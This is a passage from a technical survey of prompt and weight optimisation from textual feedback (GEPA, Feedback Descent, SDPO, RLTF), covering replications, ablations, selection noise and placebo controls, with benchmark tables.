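Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini. They left out GRPO because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. GEPA raised the average over the six tasks from 53.03 to 65.22. TextGrad reached 59.14, MIPROv2 58.67 and Trace 56.30, all with similar rollout budgets. TextGrad and Trace used the same scores and feedback function, but they couldn't take separate feedback for each module.

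An optional step called Merge takes two candidates that share an ancestor but had different modules revised, and combines the better version of each module. Merge raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 66.36 but lowered Qwen3-8B's to 52.40. On IFBench, Qwen3-8B scored 28.23 with Merge, below the 36.90 it scored with the starting prompts.

GPT-4.1 Mini also did well with prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, averaging 62.03, so at least some of their content is about the task rather than specific to one model. But prompts don't always transfer well. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on algebra and science questions, then gave them to other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a hand-written prompt than with the transferred one on both benchmarks, as did GLM 5 on algebra.

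Dumitrescu and colleagues ran the best independent check so far, scoring each of the prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had released for GPT-4.1 Mini five times. On AIME-2025, the published score for GEPA was 59.33, but no method averaged more than 50.7 in the new runs. That is close to the 49.33 that Agrawal and colleagues had reported for the starting prompt, so GEPA's large gain on AIME was probably mostly chance. On IFBench, GEPA still improved on the starting prompt, but its gain shrank from 4.9 points to 2.4.

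GEPA can also fail to improve a prompt at all. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse a user's actions in the same cases as a human respondent. With GPT-5 mini as the reflection model and about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA never found an instruction better than the original. The metric only recorded whether the model's endorsement matched the human's. The selection set had 1,000 prompts, so the budget allowed at most eight full scorings.

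Small differences in set-up can also hinder a replication. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) kept GEPA's original budgets and starting prompts but switched off Qwen3-8B's thinking mode to save compute. It had to leave out PUPA because the system could parse too few of the model's outputs.

### What a rollout count leaves out

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But there was no way to tell at that point that the search could stop, and GEPA went on to use 3,593. The ratio of total rollouts ranges from 3.4 on HoVer to 13 on the mathematics tasks.

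The count is unfair to GEPA in another respect. GEPA's total includes rollouts on the selection set, while GRPO's 24,000 covers only training. GRPO also ran validation every 20 steps to decide which version of the model to keep, which on HotpotQA would add 7,500 rollouts (25 passes over 300 questions).

GEPA's cost includes calls to the reflection model as well as rollouts. These calls are few but long, and Agrawal and colleagues counted between 17 and 92 per task. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) recorded the costs of several prompt optimisers and found that calls to the optimising model processed more tokens and cost more each than calls to the model doing the task, enough to affect the total significantly. With GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, GEPA cost $86 for all six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues give no comparable figure for GRPO, which ran on rented or owned GPUs, so their experiment doesn't show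 how much money GEPA saved.

A trainer can run GRPO's rollouts in parallel, but GEPA in its original form makes proposals one at a time, because each depends on the result of the last. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) cut GEPA's running time by a factor of three to four by making several proposals at once, mostly with equal or better test scores. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) also ran proposals concurrently and reduced the number of full passes over the selection set from 30 to 20.

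A learned prompt is often longer than the original, and the user pays for the extra tokens on every call, whereas a model trained with GRPO keeps its old prompt. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened the prompt of a tool-call reviewer from 358 to 1,599 tokens and improved two measures by 1.5 and 2.8 points. A learned prompt can also shorten the model's output. The MATH-500 prompt that asked for only a boxed answer cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727 and made responses 30% faster.

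*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a better way to compare training methods is to plot the resources each one needs to reach different levels of quality. A method can need the fewest resources to reach a modest score and still never reach a high one. AIME-2025 may be an example, since GEPA reached 32% with a thirteenth of GRPO's rollouts but did not reach 38%.

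### Feedback Descent

Counting evaluations makes more sense when evaluation uses most of the resources, as in the search for drug molecules. Lee and colleagues tested Feedback Descent on this problem as well as on prompts. The method keeps the best text found so far. In each round, a language model proposes a new version. An evaluator compares the two and returns a preference and a written *rationale*, which explains why the winner is better and what could still improve. The model reads all the rationales collected since the last improvement before it makes its next proposal. When a new version wins, it becomes the current best and the method clears the list of rationales.

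When Feedback Descent optimises prompts, its evaluator runs both versions on the same examples and sorts the examples by which version got them right. A language model then suggests what kinds of input the two prompts handle differently, and a statistical test discards suggestions that the data do not support. On the four GEPA benchmarks other than mathematics, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 with Qwen3-8B, against 61.3 for GEPA, and 66.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, against 67.0. Feedback Descent does not use a Pareto frontier, so these results are another sign that a simpler search can be enough.

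In the molecule experiments the text is a SMILES string, a standard way of writing a chemical structure as a line of characters. The aim is a molecule that binds strongly to a given protein and also has the general properties of a drug. A simulation called docking estimates the binding energy, where a more negative number means stronger binding, and a formula called QED rates drug-likeness from 0 to 1. The combined score is

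score = −(docking energy) − 10 × (1 − QED).

Stanford AI Lab gives an example with two candidate molecules for the protein ADRB1. The first has a docking energy of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, so it scores 5.04. The second is metoprolol, a common heart drug, with −7.1 and 0.714, and it scores 4.24. The two scores show only that the first is better overall. The written feedback adds that the first molecule has no basic amine, a chemical group that would let it bond with a particular part of the protein, and that this explains its weaker binding. An obvious next step is to keep the first molecule's rigid structure and add an amine.

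Lee and colleagues ran the method on six proteins and compared it with several specialised optimisers. REINVENT uses reinforcement learning, and GP-BO fits a statistical model to the scores of molecular graphs. The last row gives the best score among about 260,000 molecules in the DOCKSTRING database.

| | ADRB1 | PGR | PPARA | PPARG | CDK2 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 8.53 | 8.06 | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.17 | 7.36 |
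| REINVENT | 9.02 | 8.27 | 8.43 | 8.35 | 8.23 | 8.14 |
| GP-BO | 10.55 | 9.31 | 9.68 | 9.49 | 9.07 | 8.69 |
| Feedback Descent | 10.62 | 9.62 | 9.92 | 10.19 | 9.80 | 9.30 |
| Best in the database | 11.33 | 9.74 | 9.91 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 9.31 |

Feedback Descent had the highest score of any optimiser on all six proteins, and on three of them its score was higher than that of any molecule in the database. According to Stanford AI Lab, it needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT on average. These scores come from simulation, and nobody has made the molecules and measured how well they bind.

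The saving can't all be due to the feedback on each attempt. The language model's original training included text about chemistry, and its prompt described the target protein. The feedback also compared each candidate with compounds known to be active. REINVENT had only the score. TextGrad also has a language model edit molecules in response to text, but it did worse than REINVENT on every protein. Lee and colleagues attribute this to memory, since over 1,000 steps TextGrad used only the latest molecule each time, while Feedback Descent could draw on the rationales from earlier failures.

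## Is it the textual feedback that produces the gains?

The molecule experiments raise a problem that applies to GEPA and similar optimisers. These systems do several things at once, and a higher final score doesn't show which of them helped. An optimised prompt could beat the original for any of these reasons:

- The feedback gave the reflection model a fact about the task that it could not have known otherwise.
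- The reflection model already knew how to write good prompts, and would have improved a one-line prompt without any feedback.
- The optimiser tried many prompts and kept the one with the best score.
- The new prompt changed the format of the answers, so that the grader accepted more of them.

Format overlaps with the others, since a formatting rule can come from feedback, general knowledge or a lucky guess. It is still worth separating, because a developer will want to know whether the model got better at the task or only at satisfying the grader.

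### Writing prompts without seeing any examples

One test is to hide the feedback and measure how much of the gain remains. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, did this with Qwen3.5-9B, which both answered the questions and wrote the prompts. Their optimiser resembles GEPA, but each of its 20 iterations produces five new prompts, each with its own group of three training examples. It tests each prompt on its group, and only the best one can advance to the selection set.

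Zhou and Cheng compared nine strategies, most of which change what the reflection model sees. Five of them bear most directly on the value of feedback:

- **Failures only:** three wrong answers, with feedback.
- **Balanced mix:** both right and wrong answers, with feedback.
- **Natural mix:** three answers drawn at random, with feedback.
- **Blind with testing:** only the current prompt and a description of the task, but the optimiser still tests the new prompts on examples.
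- **Blind:** the same, except that one new prompt goes straight to the selection set without the small test.

Besides LiveBench-Math, HotpotQA and IFBench, they used OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). These are the scores on held-out questions:

| | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
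| Starting prompt | 34.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 37.6 | 30.0 | |
| Failures only | 67.7 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 8.0 |
| Balanced mix | 62.2 | 68.9 | 62.7 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 7.5 |
| Natural mix | 47.3 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 40.2 | 32.5 | 3.6 |
| Blind with testing | 46.3 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 4.5 |
| Blind | 40.8 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 1.4 |

Across the five datasets, showing failures gained an average of 3.5 points more than blind writing with testing, but that lead comes entirely from LiveBench-Math. On the other four, blind writing with testing averaged 1.0 point higher. It also tied with the balanced mix for the best average rank over all five.

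The cleanest comparison is between the natural mix and blind writing with testing, because both test new prompts on randomly drawn examples. Seeing the examples and feedback made the result 0.8 points worse on average. The small test added 3.1 points to blind writing, partly because it let the optimiser choose among five prompts instead of taking the first.

Zhou and Cheng ran only one search for each strategy and dataset, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one strategy is better than another. In one search on GPQA, the optimiser kept the starting prompt, yet that same prompt scored 1.1 points higher than it had in its own evaluation. A reflection model larger than 9 billion parameters might also make better use of feedback.

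The LiveBench-Math result needs a closer look, since it would be remarkable if a prompt doubled a model's ability at mathematics. Zhou and Cheng suggest that learning from failures may have improved reusable reasoning procedures, although they say their data don't establish this. The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. Some multiple-choice questions in this dataset ask the model to write its chosen letter five times. The balanced-mix prompt quotes feedback on an answer of "EEEEE", which the grader marked wrong because the expected answer was "E". The failures-only prompt tells the model to ignore requests to duplicate the letter and put exactly one character in the box. These two prompts got the two highest scores, while at least three of the lower-scoring prompts told the model to repeat the letter if the question asked for it. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give the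 single letter the grader required, even when the question asked for five.

This is still evidence that feedback can matter. The blind prompts included an instruction to answer with a single letter, but the task description gave a prompt writer no reason to override an explicit request in the question. The feedback contained a fact about the grader that the reflection model could hardly have guessed.

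### Feedback with wrong answers in it

If feedback works like a gradient, false feedback should push the prompt in the wrong direction. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* tests this prediction with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest GPQA questions, Web of Lies logic puzzles, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs, the experimenters replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, such as the next option in the list for GPQA.

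With 30 runs per condition and no selection among prompts, the wrong answers caused no significant drop on any of the three tasks. Leaving the answers out caused a significant drop only on Web of Lies. Just asking the model to improve the prompt, without showing it any examples, raised scores on GPQA and arithmetic, though optimisation with feedback did better on arithmetic and Web of Lies.

So seeing examples and feedback helped, but it didn't seem to matter whether the feedback was correct. The paper's explanation is that optimised prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short enough to stay within the length limit. A reflection model can learn such advice from the outputs, whichever answer the feedback labels as correct.

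One of the best Web of Lies prompts worked because of a mistake in the feedback. In these puzzles, the model must work out who is telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer is "unknown". A language model acting as critic wrongly stated that all three people in one puzzle were truthful. The reflection model then wrote a rule that the puzzles always have definite answers. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because when the model answered "unknown", it had usually stopped reasoning too early. Runs with accurate feedback produced milder advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown", and the model often still stopped too early.

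These experiments could have missed a moderate effect. With 30 runs, they had a 79% chance of detecting a large one (0.8 standard deviations). The runs that selected among prompts had only five repetitions and a 12% chance of doing so. The feedback also gave the reflection model little information beyond the supposed right answer. A false list of missing articles would presumably do more harm in GEPA's HotpotQA system.

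### Better answers or better formatting?

GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on MATH-500 by 5.6 points with a prompt full of formatting rules. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra and colleagues checked every problem whose result changed. Of the 250 test problems, 18 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had originally reached its 4,096-token limit without producing an answer. In the other 6, its original answer was mathematically equivalent to the key but in the wrong form, such as 106 instead of 106°.

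They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a mathematical mistake. They couldn't read the reasoning in the 12 unfinished attempts, so they can't rule out such a correction in those. Getting a model to finish within the token limit is useful, but raising the limit might have achieved the same thing without any optimisation.

The same experiment with Qwen3.8-27B produced a larger gain, from 82.8% to 90.4%. With GEPA's prompt, the model solved 22 problems that it had missed with the original and missed 3 that it had solved. Only one request timed out under each prompt, so timeouts don't explain the difference. The biggest increase was in intermediate algebra, from 63.5% to 92.3% on 52 problems. Nobody has done a comparable audit of these answers, and this prompt also included instructions to box the answer and avoid long exhaustive searches. Better reasoning may account for some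 of the gain, but this hasn't been shown.

On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. With Qwen, it used 1,220 evaluations and then returned the starting prompt unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues reported a 20-point gain from GEPA, but their task was different. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs to read, so there were no search queries for GEPA to improve.

### How much of a gain can be luck?

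When an optimiser scores many prompts on the same tasks and keeps the best, the winner's score includes some good luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this effect. If none of k new prompts is really better than the original, the best of them will still appear better by about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of tasks and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the original's. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, σ was 0.181, and GEPA scored 9 candidates on 100 tasks. Then σ/√n is 0.0181 and √(2 ln 9) is 2.10, which gives an apparent gain of 3.8 points.

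This overstates the luck somewhat, because √(2 ln k) is an upper bound that is loose when k is small. The expected maximum of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.7 points here. Giummarra and colleagues found a similar median of 2.6 points in a simulation, with a gain above 4.6 in one case out of twenty. GEPA gained 1.3 points on these 100 tasks, less than luck alone would typically produce, and lost 0.8 points on the test questions.

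On MATH-500, where GEPA scored only 3 candidates, the simulated gain from luck had a median of 1.9 points and exceeded 4.9 in one case out of twenty. The observed gain was 6.0, and it carried over to the test set. The formula seems to separate these two runs well, but it isn't a reliable test because it treats the candidates as independent, although each is usually a revision of another. It also doesn't account for other reasons a gain may not last. For example, SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions, raised Qwen's selection score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, about twice what the formula gives for the same method with DeepSeek, but the test score fell by 3.2 points.

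Zhou and Cheng saw similar drops from the selection set to the test set. Averaged over their nine strategies, the gain on IFBench fell from 10.7 points to 2.9, and a gain of 4.9 points on GPQA became a loss of 1.7.

Scores also vary between whole searches. *AdaGEPA* (2026) includes five runs of ordinary GEPA on HoVer, with scores from 38.33 to 44.00. AdaGEPA, a modified version, scored 2.47 points higher on average, but only 0.25 points higher if the run in which GEPA did worst is excluded. A difference of two or three points between single runs of two optimisers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

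Trying more prompts can also bring gains. On Web of Lies, keeping the best of five new prompts at each step worked significantly better than accepting every edit. Testing one new prompt and rejecting it if it did worse gave no significant improvement. In that experiment, selection helped more by giving the optimiser extra chances to find a good prompt than by protecting it from bad edits.

### Can scores alone find a good prompt?

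Selection works only if the scores distinguish better prompts from worse ones. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in prompts' measured scores into real differences between prompts and noise from sampling the model's responses. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, a score from 30 questions with two responses each has a standard error of 6.5 points, so two prompts that differ by 5 points are hard to tell apart.

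The real differences between prompts were large compared with the noise on IFBench, but the noise was larger on AIME. Adding AIME questions didn't help, because different questions favoured different prompts and these preferences cancelled out in the average. Gao and colleagues therefore selected the two AIME questions on which the prompts differed most, and used them to train a language model, by reinforcement learning, to write prompts. Its only reward was the accuracy of a frozen Qwen3-4B model using those prompts. The resulting prompts beat GEPA's on reasoning benchmarks.

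So an optimiser can write a good prompt without textual feedback, even on a task where GEPA struggles. Feedback may still save rollouts, however. When Gao and colleagues trained on all 30 questions, a single step compared 16 prompts and used up to 960 responses, whereas GEPA's entire search on AIME in the six-task experiment used 1,839 rollouts.

### Scores, summaries and full traces

A more direct approach is to keep the optimiser the same and change how much it can read. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that improves a *harness*, the code around a model that determines what to store, retrieve and put in the prompt. (Lee also led the work on Feedback Descent.) A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 writes each new harness. It can search files containing the code, scores and execution traces of all earlier attempts, and in the most demanding setting it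 read a median of 82 files per iteration.

The comparison used three classification tasks, such as predicting a disease from a list of symptoms, with a frozen GPT-OSS-120B model as the classifier. In every condition, the agent could read the earlier code and scores. The table gives the accuracy of the harnesses it proposed:

| What else the agent could read | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 41.3 |
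| Summaries written by a language model | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Full execution traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With full traces, a typical harness was better than the best one from either of the other conditions. Summaries didn't help, and Lee and colleagues suggest that summarising may discard the details needed for diagnosis. Since nothing else about the method changed, this is strong evidence that this agent gained a lot from reading traces.

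It is less clear what in the traces helped, because they include the prompts sent to the classifier and so show the agent what the data look like as well as what went wrong. The accuracies were also measured on the tasks used during the search, not on held-out tasks. On text classification, *MoMHa* (2026) reports best accuracies of 41.0% with scores alone and 57.0% with full traces, but these are too close to the earlier figures to count as an independent confirmation.

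Lee and colleagues also ran GEPA on these tasks with the same number of evaluations. The harnesses it produced had a median accuracy of 32.6% and a best of 40.2%. A control that wrote independent variations of the starting code, without learning from earlier attempts, had a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%. GEPA reads only a short sample of feedback at each step and was designed for prompts, so it may be a poor fit for this problem. But the result shows that an optimiser can read textual feedback without gaining anything from it.

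Summaries can work better than raw records when the records are hard to read. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), a language model revised the program that controls an agent. When the model received a written analysis of the agent's rollouts, the return stayed above 839 through four revisions. When it received the full table of rollout data, the return fell to 415 at the second revision, although both versions reached high returns in the end. The return collapsed when the model got no feedback from execution.

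More detailed feedback also helped in *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026), where a language model plans the search for solutions to combinatorial problems. On one problem, a version that received feedback only on individual solutions stopped improving after 20 evaluations, while one that also received feedback on the progress of the search kept improving.

Records of earlier attempts may matter more than detailed feedback on the latest one. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) optimises low-level programs for graphics processors and reached an average speed-up of 2.52 times. Removing the records of earlier attempts lowered this to 2.00 times, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Removing the detailed measurements, which left only correctness and total running time as feedback, caused a smaller drop.

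### Comparing successful and failed rollouts

A reflection model can also write its own explanation from traces and a pass-or-fail score. Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, applied GRPO's idea of comparing attempts at the same task to the instructions of a frozen model:

1. The system attempts each of up to 40 tasks four times with the current instructions and gives each attempt a 0 or 1.
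2. If some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, an optimiser model looks for the earliest visible difference in what they did and proposes a rule. If all four succeed or all four fail, it looks for behaviour that several such tasks have in common.
3. It checks the proposed rules against evidence from the other tasks. A rule to give only the answer, for example, may need an exception if a successful attempt elsewhere also gave an explanation.
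4. It applies a few edits and keeps the new instructions if they raise the success rate on a validation set.

The second step lets TextualRL learn something from a task even when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO makes no update. The lesson is only a hypothesis, because knowing how the attempts all failed isn't enough to tell what would have worked.

With GPT-5.5 as the optimiser model, TextualRL raised Qwen3.8-27B's average over six benchmarks from 55.6% to 71.0%. Huai and colleagues also tested instructions that a language model wrote in one pass, without optimisation. These improved Qwen's score by less than 2 points, so general knowledge of how to write instructions explains little of the improvement.

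With GPT-5.5 as the frozen model, most of the gain on simulated household tasks was available without any feedback, but almost none of the gain on spreadsheets was. One-pass instructions raised success on the household tasks from 83.6% to 93.3%, and TextualRL reached 95.5%. On spreadsheets, one-pass instructions raised the score only from 41.8% to 43.2%, while TextualRL reached 82.5%.

The stronger optimiser model wasn't essential either. When Qwen3.8-27B revised its own instructions, the average was 69.7%. With one attempt per task instead of four, the average was 68.4%, so about five sixths of the gain didn't depend on comparing attempts at the same task. The remaining 2.5 points may come from the comparisons or from having four times as many rollouts. They are probably not noise, because three repetitions of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.26 points.

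### Placebo feedback

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of useful feedback from the effect of more text and more attempts. A *placebo*, which is a message that looks like feedback but lacks the relevant information, can separate them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes one for models that write software tests. The real feedback records which faults each earlier test detected. The placebo keeps the same format and history length but assigns the faults to tests at random, and both use the same number of model calls.

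*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) used a placebo to study small models repairing their own programs. Models that saw only their previous code did worse than models that started from scratch. Adding facts from running the program removed this disadvantage, but repair still did no better than using the same number of attempts to write new programs. The study covers only small models repairing single programs, whereas a lesson stored in a prompt can help on many later tasks. Even so, it shows why an improvement over the previous attempt isn't enough to prove that feedback is worth using.

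None of the GEPA results covered here includes a placebo of this kind. Meta-Harness gives the best evidence so far that traces add something beyond scores, but only in one setting, with a very capable agent. For prompts, the case for feedback is strongest where it reveals a fact that the reflection model couldn't predict, such as a missing article or a grader's odd convention. On tasks without such facts, blind rewriting and selection have often done about as well as rewriting with feedback.

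## Can textual feedback train the weights too?

The same prompt is used for every question, so a prompt optimiser can use only lessons that apply to many of them. The error message about line 73 of separateSquares would be useless in a prompt, since the next program will have different code on line 73. A method that trains the weights can still learn from the message, because it helps show which tokens in that one answer should become less probable. SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, works this way.

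### How SDPO turns feedback into an update

*Self-distillation* trains a model to do without a certain text what it already does with that text in its prompt. In SDPO the text is feedback on the model's own answer, and the same model has two roles. The *student* sees only the question, while the *self-teacher* also sees the feedback. A training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes several answers to a question, usually 8.
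2. The environment runs each answer and returns a result, such as an error message.
3. For each answer, the trainer builds a prompt for the self-teacher. If any answer in the group passed the tests, the prompt shows it as a correct solution. If none did, the prompt contains the error message instead.
4. The trainer runs the student's original answer through the self-teacher and records the probability of every possible next token at each position. The self-teacher doesn't write an answer of its own.
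5. The trainer changes the weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the self-teacher's.

Step 4 takes little extra time, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing answer at once but has to write a new answer one token at a time.

For a question x, an answer y and feedback f, the loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ stopgrad π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) ).

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. "Stopgrad" means the trainer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, the trainer could reduce the loss by training the model to ignore the feedback.

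Minimising this loss amounts to a policy-gradient update in which each possible token has its own advantage:

A(token) = log [ π(token | question, feedback) / π(token | question) ],

where both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable, negative if it makes the token less probable, and zero if it changes nothing.

In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B answered with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so the fix is to remove the `+ 1`. The decision comes right after `range(1, n`. The paper shows the advantages there only as colours, so the probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic:

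| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| `)` | 0.04 | 0.85 | +3.06 |

If other tokens share the remaining probability, the loss at this position is about 2.0. The loss is close to zero at `def` or `return`, where the feedback hardly changes the probabilities. GRPO would give every token of the failed answer, including `def`, the same negative advantage. The feedback contained no corrected code, so SDPO depends on the model's ability to infer the error from three words.

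The self-teacher shares the student's weights, so it changes during training, which can make training unstable. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely on programming problems, training eventually diverged and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% when they froze the self-teacher at its initial weights, and 49.3% and 50.6% with two methods that let it change slowly.

### Results on programming and science questions

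The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems published between February and May 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. The GRPO baseline included several recent improvements, and two newer algorithms that also learn from scores, GSPO and CISPO, did no better than GRPO. A badly tuned baseline is therefore a less likely explanation for SDPO's lead than for the result in the comparison with GEPA.

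However, the model was trained on the same problems it was tested on. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists all 131 questions as both the training set and the evaluation set. Training used "public" tests and evaluation used "private" ones, but the public tests were a random half of the private tests. The 48.8% therefore measures how often the model could solve problems it had practised on, with code that also passed tests it had not seen, rather than its skill on new problems.

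Qwen3-8B was trained on these questions for 80 steps, while the public leaderboard tests models as released, so its score can't be meaningfully compared with the 40.5% that Hübotter and colleagues quote from the leaderboard for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is still informative because both had the same advantage.

Other experiments used held-out questions in four sciences and in tool use. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% over two models and GRPO about 67%. The largest difference was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 67.7%, each with its best settings for that task. GRPO did better in biology with both models. But these environments returned only a score, so the self-teacher's extra text was a correct answer from the same group. The results therefore support self-distillation as a way to assign credit, but the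 experiments didn't test learning from error messages.

### What the error messages add

An ablation on LiveCodeBench comes closer to isolating the text. Hübotter and colleagues changed what the self-teacher could see and trained a student with each version for 60 steps:

| What the self-teacher sees | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Environment output, such as an error message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
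| A correct solution by the model itself | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Pass-or-fail scores are enough to find a correct solution among the model's own answers, so the second row uses no information that GRPO lacks. Adding the environment output, with the storage and algorithm unchanged, raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points, which is the best estimate of what the text contributed. If the ablation followed the published prompt template, the self-teacher saw an error message only when every answer in the group had failed. The gain would then come from the questions on which GRPO makes no update.

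With error messages alone, the student did less well, reaching 39.9%, slightly below GRPO's 41.2% after 80 steps. Adding the student's original attempt to the prompt also made results worse. The self-teacher's new answer then produced the same environment output as the first attempt in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the attempt was left out, which suggests that the self-teacher was repeating the student's mistakes.

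Another ablation averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in the answer received the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so part of the benefit comes from better information about the whole answer and part from locating the mistake. Training on correct answers written by the initial self-teacher reached only 42.7%, which suggests that correcting the student's own attempts also matters.

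The student ended up more accurate than the initial self-teacher, at 48.3% against 42.5%. The self-teacher's own improvement during training can't fully explain this, since a student trained with a frozen self-teacher reached 48.8%. The student probably does better because it keeps writing new answers and getting new feedback, so over many steps it learns from far more feedback than the self-teacher sees in a single prompt. For the same reason, SDPO can make progress on a single hard question before it has found any correct answer.

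SDPO needs a model that can interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO was slight for small Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that SDPO will work better still on stronger models, but this is an extrapolation from tests on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

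SDPO's advantages are biased because they come from feedback rather than reward, and SDPO has no equivalent of GEPA's selection set for rejecting bad updates.

### Learning from a revised answer

Song and colleagues' RLTF (reinforcement learning from text feedback) has the model write a new answer after reading a critique. In their experiments, Qwen3-235B critiqued the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained. The aim is to improve the model's first answer, because users usually have no critique to offer and want a good answer straight away.

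The obvious approach is to run ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange of first answer, critique and revision, and reward both answers. This teaches the model to revise well when it has a critique, but it doesn't necessarily improve the first answer. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, GRPO with critiques and revisions reached 35.2% on first answers, compared with 37.3% without them.

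Song and colleagues tried two ways of using critiques to improve a model's first answers. The first is a form of self-distillation, in which the model answers, reads the critique and revises. The trainer then treats the revision as if the model had written it from the original question alone, making good revisions more probable as first answers and bad ones less probable. In SDPO, by contrast, the model only re-scores its original answer, so it never has to write a better one.

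The trainer needs a *baseline* to decide how good a revision is. GRPO would compare each revision with the others in its group. Suppose 2 of 8 first answers are right, and all 8 are right after critique. The revisions then all get the same score, so GRPO makes no update even though the critiques fixed all six wrong answers.

Using the average score of the *first* answers as the baseline avoids the problem. That average is 0.25 in the example, so each correct revision gets an advantage of +0.75. The signal from correct revisions disappears only when the first answers are all correct too, when there is nothing left to learn. In the ablations, this baseline did better than GRPO's on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics. It also did better than imitating only the correct revisions with no baseline.

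The second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer. The trainer shows it the question and the answer, and adds a loss for each critique token it predicts badly, alongside the usual reward. Learning to predict criticism can improve the model's answers. To predict that a critic will object to the third step of an argument, the model has to represent what is wrong with that step, and it uses the same weights to produce its answers.

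In a simplified setting analysed by Song and colleagues, a model that succeeds with probability ε needs on the order of 1/ε rollouts to estimate even one component of the reward gradient reliably. Llama succeeded on 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles before training, so it would need about 1,000 rollouts. A critique gives the model something to learn from after every failure.

The table gives scores for first answers, without a critique. The first seven rows are percentages and the last two are ratings from 1 to 10. The names in brackets are the training datasets.

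| | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, with revision | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
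| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (fiction) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
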